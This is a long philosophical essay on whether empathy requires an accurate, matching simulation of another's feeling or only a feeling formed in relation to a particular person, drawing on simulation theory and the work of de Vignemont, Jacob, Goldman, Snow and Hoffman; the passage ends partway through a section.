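# Does empathy require an accurate simulation of another mind, or only one formed in relation to a particular individual?

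## Empathy, simulation and the two requirements

Empathy is the capacity to take in what another individual feels or thinks, often by feeling some of it oneself. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers of animal behaviour have never agreed on a definition. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, collected forty-three, which differed on, among other things, whether the two people's emotions must match. In 2021, Eklund and Meranius proposed a consensus wording in which empathising means understanding, feeling and sharing what someone else feels while keeping self and other distinct. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, consider this too narrow. In their counterexample, Peter is angry about treatment he takes to be radically unfair. Anne, who thinks it was not really unfair, is not angry but feels sorry for him. Newen and colleagues count this as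 empathy because they use the word broadly enough to include sympathy and compassion. Someone using it more strictly would say that Anne sympathises with Peter but does not empathise with him.

The disagreement over Anne rests on a general question about what kind of simulation empathy requires. Someone who simulates another's state produces in themselves a state that stands in for it, usually by running their own mental processes on different inputs. For instance, imagining an injection can engage one's own pain system without any needle. The target is the individual with whom someone empathises. The match requirement is the claim that empathy occurs only if the empathiser's state resembles the target's actual state. The relation requirement is the claim that the empathiser's state must arise from attending to a particular target and be about that target, whether or not it matches the target's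 state.

Both labels are for convenience, and other names appear in the literature. De Vignemont and Jacob (2012), in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, call the first requirement the "interpersonal similarity condition"; other writers call it isomorphism, congruence or affective matching. The second has no single name. De Vignemont and Jacob cover much of it with a "causal path condition" (the target's state causes the empathiser's) and an "ascription condition" (the empathiser is aware of the target's state). Harrelson (2020), in *Intention and empathy*, writes of a "dependence condition" and of "indexing" one's state to another person. The two requirements are compatible, and de Vignemont and Jacob impose both. Researchers disagree about whether empathy requires the first.

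Hume and Adam Smith wrote "sympathy" for much of what "empathy" now covers. Robert Vischer coined the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", for an imaginative engagement with works of art, and Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) extended it to people. Vendrell Ferran, in *Imagination in Early Phenomenological Accounts of Empathy*, lists the four kinds that Lipps recognised: empathy of activity, of mood, into nature, and into the sensuous experience of other human beings. Lipps thought that someone who sees an angry face instinctively tends to imitate it, that this tendency evokes anger, and that the onlooker projects the anger onto the face. Edward Titchener had Lipps in mind when he translated *Einfühlung* as "empathy" in 1909. Edith Stein raised an early objection, which Zahavi (2010) reports in *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding*. She argued that Lipps might explain why a feeling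 arises in the onlooker, but not how the onlooker comes to understand the other person. In the vocabulary above, Lipps's account includes a match but not the relation.

### Empathy and its neighbours

De Vignemont and Jacob use one scene to distinguish most of the relevant reactions. A baby screams as a needle goes into his shoulder. His six-year-old sister watches and tenses up as if the needle were about to enter her own shoulder. The nurse feels sorry for him. His mother, who is holding him, is pained by his pain, and De Vignemont and Jacob count only her reaction as empathy.

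The sister's reaction is a case of emotional contagion, which generally means catching a feeling from others without recognising that it comes from them or is about them. People catch panic in a crowd, or cheerfulness in a lively bar, sometimes without knowing what it is about. The sister is a slightly awkward example, since she can see whose shoulder it is. De Vignemont and Jacob class her reaction as contagion because it is centred on her own body, where she is bracing for pain. A reflexive response is simpler still, because a cue such as a cry or a wince triggers it and the responder has no representation of whose state it is.

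Contagion lacks a working self-other distinction, the ability to tell one's own state from another's. Hume had already recognised this distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* singles out a passage where he wrote that when we sympathise with others' passions, we first have ideas of them that are "conceiv'd to belong to another person". In modern terms, empathy involves a modelled relation, a representation that keeps self and target apart and assigns a state to the target.

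Adding knowledge to contagion is not enough for empathy, however. De Vignemont and Jacob imagine someone who catches another person's anxiety without knowing why she feels anxious, and then hears from a third party that the other person is anxious. Her feeling matches the other person's, the other person caused it, and she knows the other person is anxious. They argue that she still does not empathise, because her knowledge does not come from her feeling. They therefore tighten the ascription condition to require that being in the shared state itself makes the empathiser aware that the target's state caused it.

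Sympathy, or empathic concern, is feeling for someone in difficulty without necessarily feeling what they feel. The nurse would be sorry for the baby in much the same way if he were frightened instead of hurt. Personal distress is also a response to someone else's trouble, but it is centred on the person who feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* illustrates personal distress with adjectives that the psychologist Daniel Batson used to detect it, including "alarmed", "upset" and "worried". The entry also notes that empathy can turn into personal distress when the feeling becomes too strong for the empathiser to keep attending to the sufferer.

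A person can also know what someone feels without sharing the feeling. For example, a walker who feels no vertigo can tell from a companion's behaviour that the companion does. Many psychologists call this "cognitive empathy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the name because it often covers any knowledge of another mind, however acquired, while empathy suggests knowing "from the inside".

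These reactions rarely occur alone. A guest at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents are going through, feel sorry for them, and resent having to be there with so much else to do. An experimenter who records only that the guest is upset has therefore not yet measured empathy.

### What "accurate" and "object" can mean

Suppose a nurse, Ana, is sitting with Ben, who is afraid as he waits for a biopsy result. Ana might be accurate about Ben in three ways. She might feel the same kind of emotion, fear rather than irritation or pity. She might meet a stricter standard and have a feeling with the same content, which she would not if Ben dreaded the treatment and she dreaded the diagnosis. Or she might predict correctly what Ben himself would report, that he is afraid and what he is afraid of. Psychologists call this last ability empathic accuracy.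 Ana could have it while feeling nothing, as the walker does with vertigo, and she could share Ben's fear while being wrong about its cause. A test of her predictions is therefore poor evidence for or against a matching feeling. As Cuff and colleagues point out, such a test also inherits any mistakes Ben makes about himself.

The match requirement mainly concerns the kind of feeling, and sometimes also its content. Its defenders ask for resemblance, not an exact copy. The mother in the vaccination scene shares the unpleasantness of her son's pain but not its bodily location. For de Vignemont and Jacob, she would be mistaken only if he felt no pain at all, so getting the shoulder wrong would not matter. Cuff and colleagues think an exact match is unlikely ever to occur. Asking only for resemblance is sensible, but if any two unpleasant feelings are similar enough, then pity matches fear and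 the requirement excludes almost nothing. Anyone who wants to test the requirement must first specify how close the resemblance has to be.

"Object" causes as much trouble, because it has three meanings. It can mean the target, who is the individual the empathiser attends to, or the intentional object, which is what a feeling is about. Harrelson gives the case of a colleague who is angry at her manager over unfair treatment. A generous listener becomes angry at the manager too, so the colleague is the target and the manager is the intentional object. In another of Harrelson's examples, the intentional objects differ. You tell me that you are sad because your spouse is in hospital, and I answer that I am sad too, about my rejected paper. Your sadness may even have caused mine, but you would hardly think my answer empathic. Lastly, "object" can mean an inanimate thing such as a landscape or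 a painting, as it could for Lipps. The "particular individual" in the relation requirement is the target.

The listener's anger is about the manager, but to meet the relation requirement it must also be about her colleague. It can be about both only if "about the target" includes being about something as it bears on the target. The listener is angry at the manager over what happened to her colleague, and would not be angry in this way about a stranger's quarrel with a different manager. Not everyone accepts that the two people's feelings should share an intentional object. Max Scheler described a friend approaching two parents who stand beside their dead child. The parents grieve for the child, but the friend's empathy, as Zahavi presents the case, has the parents' sorrow as its object, and the friend need not feel their despair.

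### Success and attempt

Some verbs for mental acts imply success. A person can try to remember a meeting that never happened, but can't remember it. Does "empathise" imply success, as "remember" does, or only an attempt, as "try to remember" does?

On Harrelson's reading, Deonna's *The Structure of Empathy* (2007) treats empathy as a "success term", so an inaccurate simulation does not count. Jacob's *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences* (2015) likewise says that a person who feels vicarious pain on behalf of someone who is in no pain "mis-empathizes". De Vignemont and Jacob had earlier written that such a person has an illusory experience of empathetic pain and cannot tell it from the real thing. Oddly, if empathy requires accuracy, whether Ana empathises with Ben depends partly on Ben, so examining Ana alone could not establish that she does. Morag (2026) reports that philosophers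 still usually picture affective empathy as a successful simulation, but rejects this picture, arguing that it relies on a mistaken idea of how similar two people are.

Harrelson objects that the success reading is too strong, because part of what makes empathy interesting is how often it fails. Clavel gives a real example in *Empathy beyond accuracy*. Lilly, who was seventeen and pregnant, took her father's silence for disappointment. He was keeping quiet to avoid pressuring her, and had wrongly guessed that she might not want an abortion. Both misjudged the other's perspective, but Clavel sees value in their attempts to take it, since they acted with each other in mind. *Being Understood in Empathy* (2026) instead places the standard of success in a conversation where two people compare and revise their interpretations of each other. A wrong first guess is then an ordinary stage of the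 process, as long as it stays open to correction.

Part of the disagreement over matching is therefore about what the word "empathy" means. Two observers can agree on everything that passed between Lilly and her father and still differ over whether either of them empathised. Accuracy still matters on the attempt reading, because someone who tries to feel what another feels is aiming for a match, and the attempt goes well or badly depending on how close they come. But on this reading, an attempt that goes badly can still be empathy.

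### Four versions of one afternoon

In each cell below, Ana is afraid. The cells differ in whether Ben is afraid too and in where Ana's fear comes from.

| | Ana's fear comes from attending to Ben and concerns him | Ana's fear is about a test of her own |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben is afraid** | Match and relation: Ana is afraid with Ben, about his result | Match only: two frightened people in one room |
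| **Ben is calm** | Relation only: Ana fears for Ben | Neither: Ana worries about herself beside a calm patient |

If matching were the only requirement, the whole top row would count as empathy, including the cell in which Ana is thinking only of herself. That is absurd, and the accounts of matching described above avoid it by also requiring a tie between Ana's state and Ben's. Contagion is similar to the top right cell, although the cause is different. If Ana caught Ben's fear without realising that it was his, her state would match his but would not be about him. Under both requirements, only the top left cell is empathy, while the relation requirement alone would include the whole left column. No one counts the bottom right as empathy, and the dispute is only about the bottom left, where Ben is calm and Ana fears for him.

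That cell covers two different situations. Ana may wrongly believe that Ben is frightened. She has then tried and failed to match his feeling, and whether this counts as empathy depends on whether empathy requires a successful match or only an attempt. But she may also know that Ben is calm, and be afraid because she has seen his scan and he has not. The psychologist Martin Hoffman would still say that she empathises, since he requires only feelings "more congruent with another's situation than with his own situation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his definition with a child who plays happily, unaware of a serious diagnosis, while an adult watches and feels sad.

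De Vignemont and Jacob reply that a definition like Hoffman's fits sympathy better. Their reply has some force, because sympathy also arises from attending to someone and is about that person, so the relation requirement cannot by itself distinguish it from empathy. Simulation is the obvious candidate for telling them apart. Ana's fear stands in for the fear Ben would have if he had seen the scan, whereas pity does not stand in for any feeling of Ben's. But suppose Ben has seen the scan, knows everything Ana knows, and has accepted it. Her fear then no longer stands in for anything he feels or would feel if he learned more. Harrelson drops the match requirement altogether, but still requires that the feeling be appropriate to the target and that the empathiser understand the target's values, temperament and history. By that standard, Ana has misunderstood Ben if she is afraid for him after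 he has accepted what the scan shows.

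## Arguments that empathy requires a matching simulation

If simulation separates empathy from sympathy, as it seemed to for Ana and Ben, then understanding empathy requires a clear definition of simulation. The most careful definitions come from a debate about how people explain and predict one another's behaviour, which dealt fairly little with feelings.

### One's own mind as a model

A chess player can predict her opponent's next move by imagining that she has the opponent's position and aims, and deciding what she would play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) introduces simulation theory with this example. Simulation theorists hold that people often use the same method to find out what others think or feel. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the view in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its most influential defender.

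Opponents of simulation theory, the "theory-theorists", think that we understand each other by applying a tacit psychological theory. One of its principles might be that people who want something, and believe a certain action will get it, will normally decide to take that action. A chess player would apply this principle to her opponent without being able to state it, much as a speaker applies rules of grammar. Gordon, Heal and Goldman reply that she doesn't need to store the principle, because she can use her own decision-making mechanism to reach her opponent's decision.

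Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare theorising about another mind and simulating it to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model of the plane and see what it does. For simulation theorists, one's own mind is the model. But a model is informative only if it behaves like the original, and Daniel Dennett doubted that imagination alone could ensure this. He argued that someone pretending to be a suspension bridge in a high wind will imagine whatever their knowledge of physics suggests, and that pretending to be another person likewise depends on a theory of persons. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other in ways they do not resemble bridges, so one person can run much the same process as another without having a theory of it.

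Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must then assume that the other person is similar to her, which is itself a piece of theory. This seems wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, without knowing any chemistry. A simulator can likewise rely on a similarity without having any belief about it. But the similarity has to be there, and she can't tell from the simulation alone when it isn't.

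Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory to understand others, and Heal gives theory a definite role. For Heal, simulation works where one thought follows sensibly from others, as when someone who wants sushi, and believes that a restaurant takes orders by phone, decides to call it. It does not work where a state has a merely physical cause. Predicting how a drug will make someone feel, for example, requires information about the drug. Pain from a needle looks more like the drug case than the sushi case, so Heal's version of simulation theory gives little support to the idea that we simulate another person's pain.

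This gap is easy to miss because writers have used the word "empathy" in two debates. Emotion Researcher's *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy* distinguishes the debate about working out what other people are thinking from the one about feeling what they feel. Karsten Stueber's definition belongs to the first, since he describes empathy as an inner imitation that serves to give us knowledge of other minds. By this definition, the chess player empathises with an opponent she wants to crush. The definition does not yet settle whether Ana must feel Ben's fear.

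### High-level and low-level simulation

The chess player simulates deliberately and knows she is doing it, which Goldman calls high-level simulation. Another standard example is visualising, in which a person uses the visual system to produce an image of something that is not in view. Some evidence suggests that seeing and visualising use the same mechanism. For example, some patients who do not perceive the left half of the space around them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine.

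Spaulding, in *Simulation Theory*, describes two directions of simulation. In "retrodictive" simulation, people start from someone's behaviour and imagine which mental states would have made them behave that way. In "projective" simulation, they start from the mental states and imagine what they would do next. Burns (2017), in *Empathy, Simulation, and Neuroscience*, describes a teacher who hands back an essay to Eve, a student who sighs and hangs her head, then reddens and stomps out. A simulation theorist would say that the teacher inwardly imitates her behaviour, arrives at disappointment and then anger, and attributes both to Eve. If he then imagined what he would do next in her place, he might predict that she will miss the following class.

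Low-level simulation is an automatic and usually unconscious response to a stimulus. For instance, seeing a disgusted face can activate some of the machinery that produces the onlooker's own disgust at rotten food. Goldman calls this machinery a mirror mechanism because it activates both when someone undergoes a state and when they perceive a sign of that state in another person. The idea came from the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to watching it. Vittorio Gallese and Goldman wrote in 1998, as quoted by Burns, that such cells create in the observer "a state that matches that of the target".

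If Gallese and Goldman are right, a match can arise without effort or any thought of the other person, but this can also happen in a panicking crowd. Burns, following Scheler, objects that simulation alone cannot distinguish empathy from contagion. The objection is hard to answer for low-level simulation, and defenders of matching generally accept that matching is not enough.

Pain felt on another's behalf does not clearly belong to either level. De Vignemont and Jacob think that it comes from imagination, but concede that people can rarely produce it at will. They compare it to tapping one's foot to music, which people start without deciding to but can stop once they notice it. Similarly, a filmgoer can stop suffering with a character by remembering that it is only a film. This differs from a reflex such as pupil dilation, which people cannot prevent.

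### Four definitions of simulation

In the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in some significant respect, such as content, feel, role in thought or neural basis. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana, and a friend who has no banana in sight visualises one. The friend's image resembles Lisa's visual experience, so it counts as a simulation, which seems right. But resemblance is mutual, so the definition also implies that Lisa is simulating her friend's imagination, even though she is only looking at a banana.

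In 2006, Goldman repaired the account by requiring that the simulating state fulfil one of its own functions by resembling the other state. One function of visual images is plausibly to resemble visual experiences, but seeing does not have the function of resembling imagery. So the friend simulates Lisa, but not the other way round.

Susan Hurley objected that defining simulation as resemblance that serves a purpose also admits cases that fit the rival view, theory-theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her objection with Rosanna, a super-reasoner who knows so much about vision that she can construct an image of a banana by inference. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and serves the purpose of an image, but she produced it from a body of information, which is how theory-theorists think we understand others. Hurley therefore defined simulation as reuse. Lisa uses her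 visual mechanism for its primary function, seeing, and her friend reuses the same type of mechanism for a different function. Rosanna does not reuse it, so she does not simulate.

Goldman gives a counterexample to the view that reusing a mental mechanism counts as simulation even without resemblance. While Lisa looks at a banana, her friend visualises the Golden Gate Bridge. The friend is reusing the right mechanism, but it would be bizarre to call an image of a bridge a simulation of seeing a banana.

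The obvious remedy is to combine the two definitions, so that one state simulates another if the first resembles the second and comes from reusing the type of mechanism whose ordinary use produced the second. The combined definition works for the cases of Lisa, Rosanna and the bridge, and it fits the common description of simulated states as "off-line". The chess player's imagined decision resembles a real one and comes from the same mechanism, but it does not make her reach for a piece.

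Heal questions whether simulation requires a shared mechanism. Suppose people had one mechanism for real decisions and another, following exactly the same logical principles, for imagined decisions. Would the chess player then have failed to simulate her opponent? Heal thinks the definition should not depend on such details. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism is the more economical hypothesis, and that our real beliefs influence our imagined decisions, which would be odd if the two systems were separate. Their reply gives a reason to believe that humans have one mechanism, but it doesn't show that a creature with two would be unable to simulate.

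A more important problem for empathy is that the combined definition, which requires both resemblance and reuse, counts unconnected mental states as simulations. Suppose Napoleon visualised a red apple in 1815 and a woman called Angelina saw one yesterday. His image resembles her experience, and he reused the type of mechanism that she used. On the combined definition, he simulated her experience, although she was born about 150 years after his death. He could not have intended to simulate her, and her experience could not have caused his image. By the same reasoning, he simulated every past and future sighting of a red apple.

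Defenders of the definition have two replies. The first is that the result is not absurd, because visual images of red apples, as a type, simulate visual experiences of red apples, so any particular image simulates every particular experience. But cats, as a type, hunt mice, and no cat alive today hunts a mouse that died in 1815, so the inference is doubtful. The second and better reply is that "mental simulation" is a technical term, like "curved space" in physics, and need not follow ordinary usage. A psychologist who wants to know whether seeing and visualising share a mechanism can use the definition regardless of what it implies about Napoleon.

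An account of empathy has to explain what ties a simulation to a particular person. Neither resemblance nor reuse of a mechanism does this, since Napoleon's image meets every condition for simulating Angelina's experience but has nothing to do with her. The same problem arises in a more ordinary case. Suppose Ben is waiting for a biopsy result, and Ana, wrongly thinking he is frightened, imagines his fear and comes to feel some of it. Because Ben is calm, her state does not resemble his and is not a simulation of it. But it does resemble the fear that other patients have felt while waiting for a result. The combined definition therefore implies that Ana is simulating those patients, whom she has never thought about, and not Ben.

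### Tying the simulation to someone

Requiring the simulator to attend to the right person would help a little, but it would not be enough to distinguish simulation from ordinary reasoning. Spaulding borrows an example from William Ramsey in which a spectator at a baseball game sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and that the pitcher has noticed, so she predicts that the pitcher will throw to first. She is thinking about the pitcher, and her thoughts about the runner may closely resemble the pitcher's. But she is using her eyes and reasoning in the normal way, to establish facts, and the resemblance is incidental. For Spaulding, a prediction comes from simulation only if its success depends on reproducing the other person's mental process in some detail. A pocket calculator, for example, reaches the same sum as a person without reproducing the person's mental process.

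Goldman ties the simulation to its target by adding a judgement. The chess player first imagines a decision, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally judges that her opponent has made that decision, which is the only step that is about the opponent. Gordon thinks that this judgement is often unnecessary. To understand Mr Tees, one can imagine being Mr Tees in his situation, as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" in the imagined thoughts refers to him. Gordon holds that imagining him this way already represents him as being in a state of mind.

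Jacob sides with Goldman in a related dispute against Gallese and Corrado Sinigaglia, who think that mirroring someone's intention can be enough to attribute it to them. Jacob replies that sharing an intention means having it oneself, while attributing it means believing that someone else has it. The same distinction applies to feelings, since a person could share Ben's fear exactly and have no opinion about Ben.

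In *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory*, Deonna and Nanay make the relation to a particular person part of the definition of simulation. One person simulates another if she imagines being in the other's situation, attributes a mental state to that person, and does so because of what she imagined. By this definition, Napoleon did not simulate Angelina, since he attributed nothing to her. Deonna and Nanay do not require the result to resemble the other person's actual state. The simulator imagines being in what she *takes* to be the other's situation, and whether the imagining succeeds does not depend on how similar the result is. But when the aim is to know what someone thinks or feels, they add, faithful replication becomes the key to success.

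Whether Ana has simulated Ben despite her mistake therefore depends on which kind of definition we use. If resemblance is part of simulation, she has not simulated his state. According to Deonna and Nanay, she has simulated him, but inaccurately. Their description seems better because it still treats her inaccurate simulation as a simulation of Ben. It also means that simulation theory alone does not establish that empathy requires a match. Philosophers who want this requirement have to add it to their account of empathy and give a reason for it.

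### Accounts that require a match

De Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer defined empathy in 2006 by four conditions. The empathiser is in an affective state, that state is "isomorphic" to the other person's (roughly, of the same kind), observing or imagining the other person's state caused it, and the empathiser knows that the other person is its source.

De Vignemont and Jacob later revised the list. They require that the target's state itself cause the empathiser's state, and that the empathiser's knowledge come from the shared feeling, for the reason shown by their example of caught anxiety. They also add a condition about caring. Jacob restates the resulting five conditions in his 2015 paper.

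| Condition | What it demands | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | The empathiser feels something | Knowing that a companion has vertigo while feeling none |
| Similarity | The feeling resembles the target's | A nurse's pity for a baby in pain |
| Cause | The target's feeling causes it | Two people whom the same event upsets separately |
| Ascription | Having the feeling makes the empathiser aware that the target's feeling caused it | Panic caught in a crowd |
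| Care | The empathiser cares about the target's emotional life | An indifferent or hostile onlooker |

The affect condition also excludes the chess player, who simulates a decision and not a feeling. The causal condition excludes cases like the one *An Epistemic Case* (2014) describes, in which two people in different places watch the same television programme and respond in the same way. They share a feeling in some sense, but neither has it because of the other.

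Caring is the most doubtful item on the list. De Vignemont and Jacob support including it with studies in which brain responses to another's pain were weaker when, for instance, the person in pain had behaved unfairly. But even if people respond less when they care less, that does not make caring part of empathy, just as darkness is not part of sleep because it helps people fall asleep. A torturer who winces along with his victim and uses the feeling to judge how far to go seems to be empathizing. Someone who reserves "empathy" for a benign response will disagree, and I doubt that an experiment could settle the matter.

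In the table, the similarity condition excludes only sympathy, which does not vary with the target's feeling as a shared feeling does. It does not exclude contagion, which satisfies it, or coincidence, because the two television viewers' feelings match perfectly. This argument for a match therefore has no force for anyone who, like Newen and colleagues, is willing to count sympathy as a form of empathy.

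The ascription condition provides a better argument. De Vignemont and Jacob regard empathy as a special way of understanding another person, to which one's own feeling contributes. Ana can learn something about Ben from her fear only if it is like his, just as a model aeroplane is a guide to the real one only if it flies like it. An unrelated feeling might accompany her knowledge of Ben, but it would not be a source of it. A match therefore matters to anyone who wants to learn about others from their own feelings. It does not follow that every attempt to learn in this way must produce a match, just as a model aeroplane can be inaccurate and still be a model.

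A related argument is that to know what her companion's vertigo feels like, the walker would apparently need to have had a similar feeling herself. But if she vividly remembers having vertigo last year, she may know well enough without feeling it now. So this argument supports a match with something in the empathiser's experience, but not necessarily with what she feels at the moment.

De Vignemont and Jacob see a difficulty in explaining how the shared feeling relates to the understanding. If the feeling comes first, it is unclear why it should lead to a belief about someone else, and why contagion does not also produce such a belief. If the belief comes first, the feeling looks superfluous. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson put the belief first. They define empathy as a case in which one person correctly believes that another feels an emotion, and this belief causes the first person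 to feel it too. De Vignemont and Jacob ask why anyone who already knows about a pain should take on the burden of feeling it.

Their own solution relies on ordinary pain being both unpleasant and felt in a particular part of the body. Empathetic pain, they suggest, is unpleasant but has no definite location, so the empathiser's expectation of a hurt shoulder or foot is not met. They propose that this mismatch makes the empathiser aware that the cause is someone else's pain. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is hard to see how it would extend to sadness or fear, which have no location in the body. *Beyond Empathy for Pain* (2022), which answers critics of the account, discusses whether it generalises to emotions. The first objection it lists concerns how far the empathiser must share the target's state at all, which is also unsettled.

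Deonna, one of those critics, gives a shorter account. If Sam empathises with Maria, then he is aware of her emotion and "feels in tune" with her. Deonna argues that these two conditions are jointly sufficient if they interact in the right way, which he calls transparency. Sam can be aware of Maria's sadness only if she is sad, though he could believe she is sad when she is not. De Vignemont and Jacob also use the word "aware" in their ascription condition. Deleting the similarity condition from their list would therefore still not let a mistaken Ana count as empathising, since she would not be aware of any fear in Ben, and no fear of his would have caused hers.

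Amy Coplan's 2011 account also requires the empathiser to feel the same kind of emotion as the target, though it may be weaker or stronger. The empathiser must reach this match by imagining the target's situation from the point of view of the person the target is, while keeping a clear sense throughout of being someone else. This excludes contagion, which lacks that sense of separateness. It also excludes someone who imagines how they themselves would feel in the target's place, even if they arrive at the right emotion, are thinking of the target and know whose feeling is whose.

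### The pain laboratory

Jacob discusses a case, devised by Joel Smith, that challenges the causal condition. A and B are taking part in a pain experiment. While A sits in the waiting room, a researcher leads B into another room, out of sight and hearing, and gives him electric shocks. A simulates B's pain. Smith thinks we should be inclined to say that A empathises with B. But B's pain cannot have caused what A feels, because no trace of it reaches the waiting room.

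Jacob doubts that this is a counterexample, for three reasons. First, if A imagines the shocks arriving at a particular place on her own body, she is bracing for pain as the baby's sister did, which is contagion. Second, A can empathise with B's pain only if B is in pain. If the machine is off, or if B has had an anaesthetic that A doesn't know about, A "would mis-empathize". Third, A may attribute pain to B simply because she knows what the experiment involves, whether or not she feels anything.

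The first and third replies describe other versions of the story, which Smith can rule out by stipulating that A feels a general distress with no location in her body, and that it is through this distress that she comes to think of B as suffering. The second reply changes the facts about B, so it doesn't address the original case, in which B really is in pain. In that case A's feeling resembles B's, she is imagining him in particular, and she is right about him, so it would be strange not to call this empathy just because the room has thick walls.

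De Vignemont and Jacob allow that someone can empathise with B after only being told about B's pain, so the empathiser need not see or hear B. B's pain still causes the empathiser's feeling, through the witness who reports it. A, however, knows only what the researchers plan to do, and she knew it before the shocks began. That plan causes both her feeling and B's pain, and the condition is meant to exclude such common causes. The exclusion was sensible for the two television viewers, who were not thinking about each other, but A is attending to a particular person. De Vignemont and Singer's earlier wording, on which *imagining* another's state may cause the feeling, fits the laboratory case better than the revision does.

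Jacob's altered version, in which B feels nothing, is a good test of the match requirement. A has the same thoughts about B and the same distress for him as before, but she is now wrong about what he feels. The question is whether she has failed to empathise or has empathised badly.

The word "mis-empathise" does not settle whether A has empathised, because "mis-" can mark an act done badly, as when someone misreads a letter, or an act that did not happen, as when a gun misfires. Jacob evidently has something like the second sense in mind, since he says that A can only empathise with B's pain if there is pain. He must be right about B's pain, because there isn't any, but people also speak of empathising with a person, and B is still there. If the object of A's empathy is B's pain, A is like someone who hallucinates a stick when there is none. If the object is B, A is like someone who sees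 a straight stick in water as bent, and she does empathise with B but is mistaken about what B feels.

The second description seems preferable for most purposes. If A now asks the researchers to stop, her request has the same explanation whether or not the anaesthetic worked. The first description is useful for asking what A learned, because a person who imagines a pain that isn't there has not learned how anyone feels. But de Vignemont and Jacob themselves class empathy as a kind of mindreading, and ordinary mindreading includes mistakes. If the spectator at the baseball game wrongly thinks that the pitcher means to throw to first, she has still attributed an intention to him. Anyone who claims that empathy, unlike other kinds of mindreading, occurs only when it is accurate needs an argument specific to empathy.

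### When one's own beliefs leak in

Simulation theory predicts a characteristic kind of mistake, which gives its proponents a particular reason to take mistakes seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simulator by default makes no adjustment and attributes to the other person whatever she herself would think or feel. This often works well enough between people in the same situation. She has to change the inputs when their situations differ, and when the people themselves differ, she has to keep some of her own beliefs and preferences from affecting the result, which simulation theorists call quarantine.

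Suppose an acquaintance will soon choose between two candidates, and one seems obviously better to you. If you imagine yourself in the polling booth, you will pick that candidate. To predict your acquaintance's vote, you may have to recall what he has said, how he dresses or what he does for fun, and try to imagine him in the booth instead. You also have to keep your own opinion out of it. This takes effort, and people often fail. In one such failure, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, people who know something assume that others know it too.

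People can project their feelings onto others as well as their beliefs. Ana, for example, has seen Ben's scan and he has not. If she imagines how he feels without setting aside what she knows, she will feel fear and attribute it to Ben, who is calm. Her fear comes from attending to Ben, but it reflects her information, not his. Shaun Gallagher makes the general objection that in such cases "I understand only myself in that other's situation". Simulation theorists agree with him about these cases, but count them as evidence for their view. They say that if people understood others by applying a theory, there would be less reason to expect errors so consistently biased towards the self. This argument treats the errors as products of simulation, so a simulation theorist who uses it cannot also hold that an inaccurate simulation is not a simulation at all.

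A simulation that leaks can still match its target. If the acquaintance prefers the same candidate as you, a careless simulation will give the right answer, and someone who assumes that everyone feels as he does will match anyone who is like him. So an experimenter who finds a match between two similar people can't tell whether one of them adjusted to the other or just relied on his own feelings. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs targets who react differently from the participants. In one brain-imaging study, for example, participants were told that the patients felt pain from the touch of a cotton swab but not from a needle.

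## Arguments that a response tied to a particular person is enough

A man who assumes that everyone feels as he does may closely match the feelings of the people around him, but his feelings do not depend on theirs. Several philosophers and psychologists have tried to define this dependence. Some think empathy requires a match as well. Others think that an account of empathy doesn't need to require a match if it describes the dependence properly.

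### What the empathiser's feeling is about

In Harrelson's wording of Sober and Wilson's definition, a listener empathizes when her belief that her colleague is angry causes her to feel anger *for* the colleague. The philosopher Nancy Snow objected in 2000 that "for" seems to make the other person the object of the feeling. If a friend tells you he is sad because his brother has died, empathy would mean being sad about the death, in a way that relates to your friend. Simply being sad about your friend would be closer to sympathy.

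Snow's definition requires both people's emotions to have the same intentional object, meaning the thing the emotion is about. For example, if a colleague is angry at her manager, a listener who empathizes is angry at the manager because the colleague is, and understands what the colleague feels. This excludes emotional contagion, because someone who becomes nervous in a room full of nervous people without knowing what worries them does not share the object of their nervousness.

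However, two people can share both a feeling and its object without empathising. Two mourners at a funeral may grieve for the same woman, know how the other feels and comfort each other, yet each grieves over his own loss. Two football fans whose team has just scored are in much the same position. Snow's "because" should exclude these pairs, since neither person feels as he does because of the other. But Harrelson thinks her phrase for empathy, "feeling with", leaves unclear how the empathiser's feeling must depend on the other person. He says that the empathiser must be sad about the other's loss "in a way that gives priority to that person".

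This priority can't be merely causal. A fan may cheer louder because everyone around him is cheering, and still think only of the goal. Emotion Researcher discusses an example from Stephen Darwall that helps show what the fan lacks. Someone who shares a father's grief for his dead child may first think how terrible it is that the child has died, and then how terrible the death is *for the father*. Football fans rarely think of a goal as wonderful for the person in the next seat.

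Kendall Walton proposes that empathy can tie your feeling to another person's without both feelings being about the same thing. Suppose your neighbour's dog, Fido, has died. The neighbour starts at every bark and weeps in the pet-food aisle, and Emotion Researcher doubts that anyone who merely imagines the loss could feel all that about Fido. But you might remember the death of your own dog, Rover, and judge that your neighbour feels *like this*. Walton defines empathy as using your own present state as a sample in this way. By his definition, someone who hears that your spouse is in hospital and replies that his paper was rejected might still be empathising, provided he uses his disappointment to understand your sadness, though it would be a poor sample. As Emotion Researcher reads the account, the empathiser need only believe that the target has the feeling.

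### When the target feels nothing of the kind

In the early 1980s, Martin Hoffman argued that requiring an empathiser's feeling to match the other person's exactly would exclude too many instances of empathy, including some in therapy and other professional relationships. His criterion was that the feeling fit the other person's situation better than the empathiser's own. This allows for empathy even when the empathiser knows that the other person does not have the feeling.

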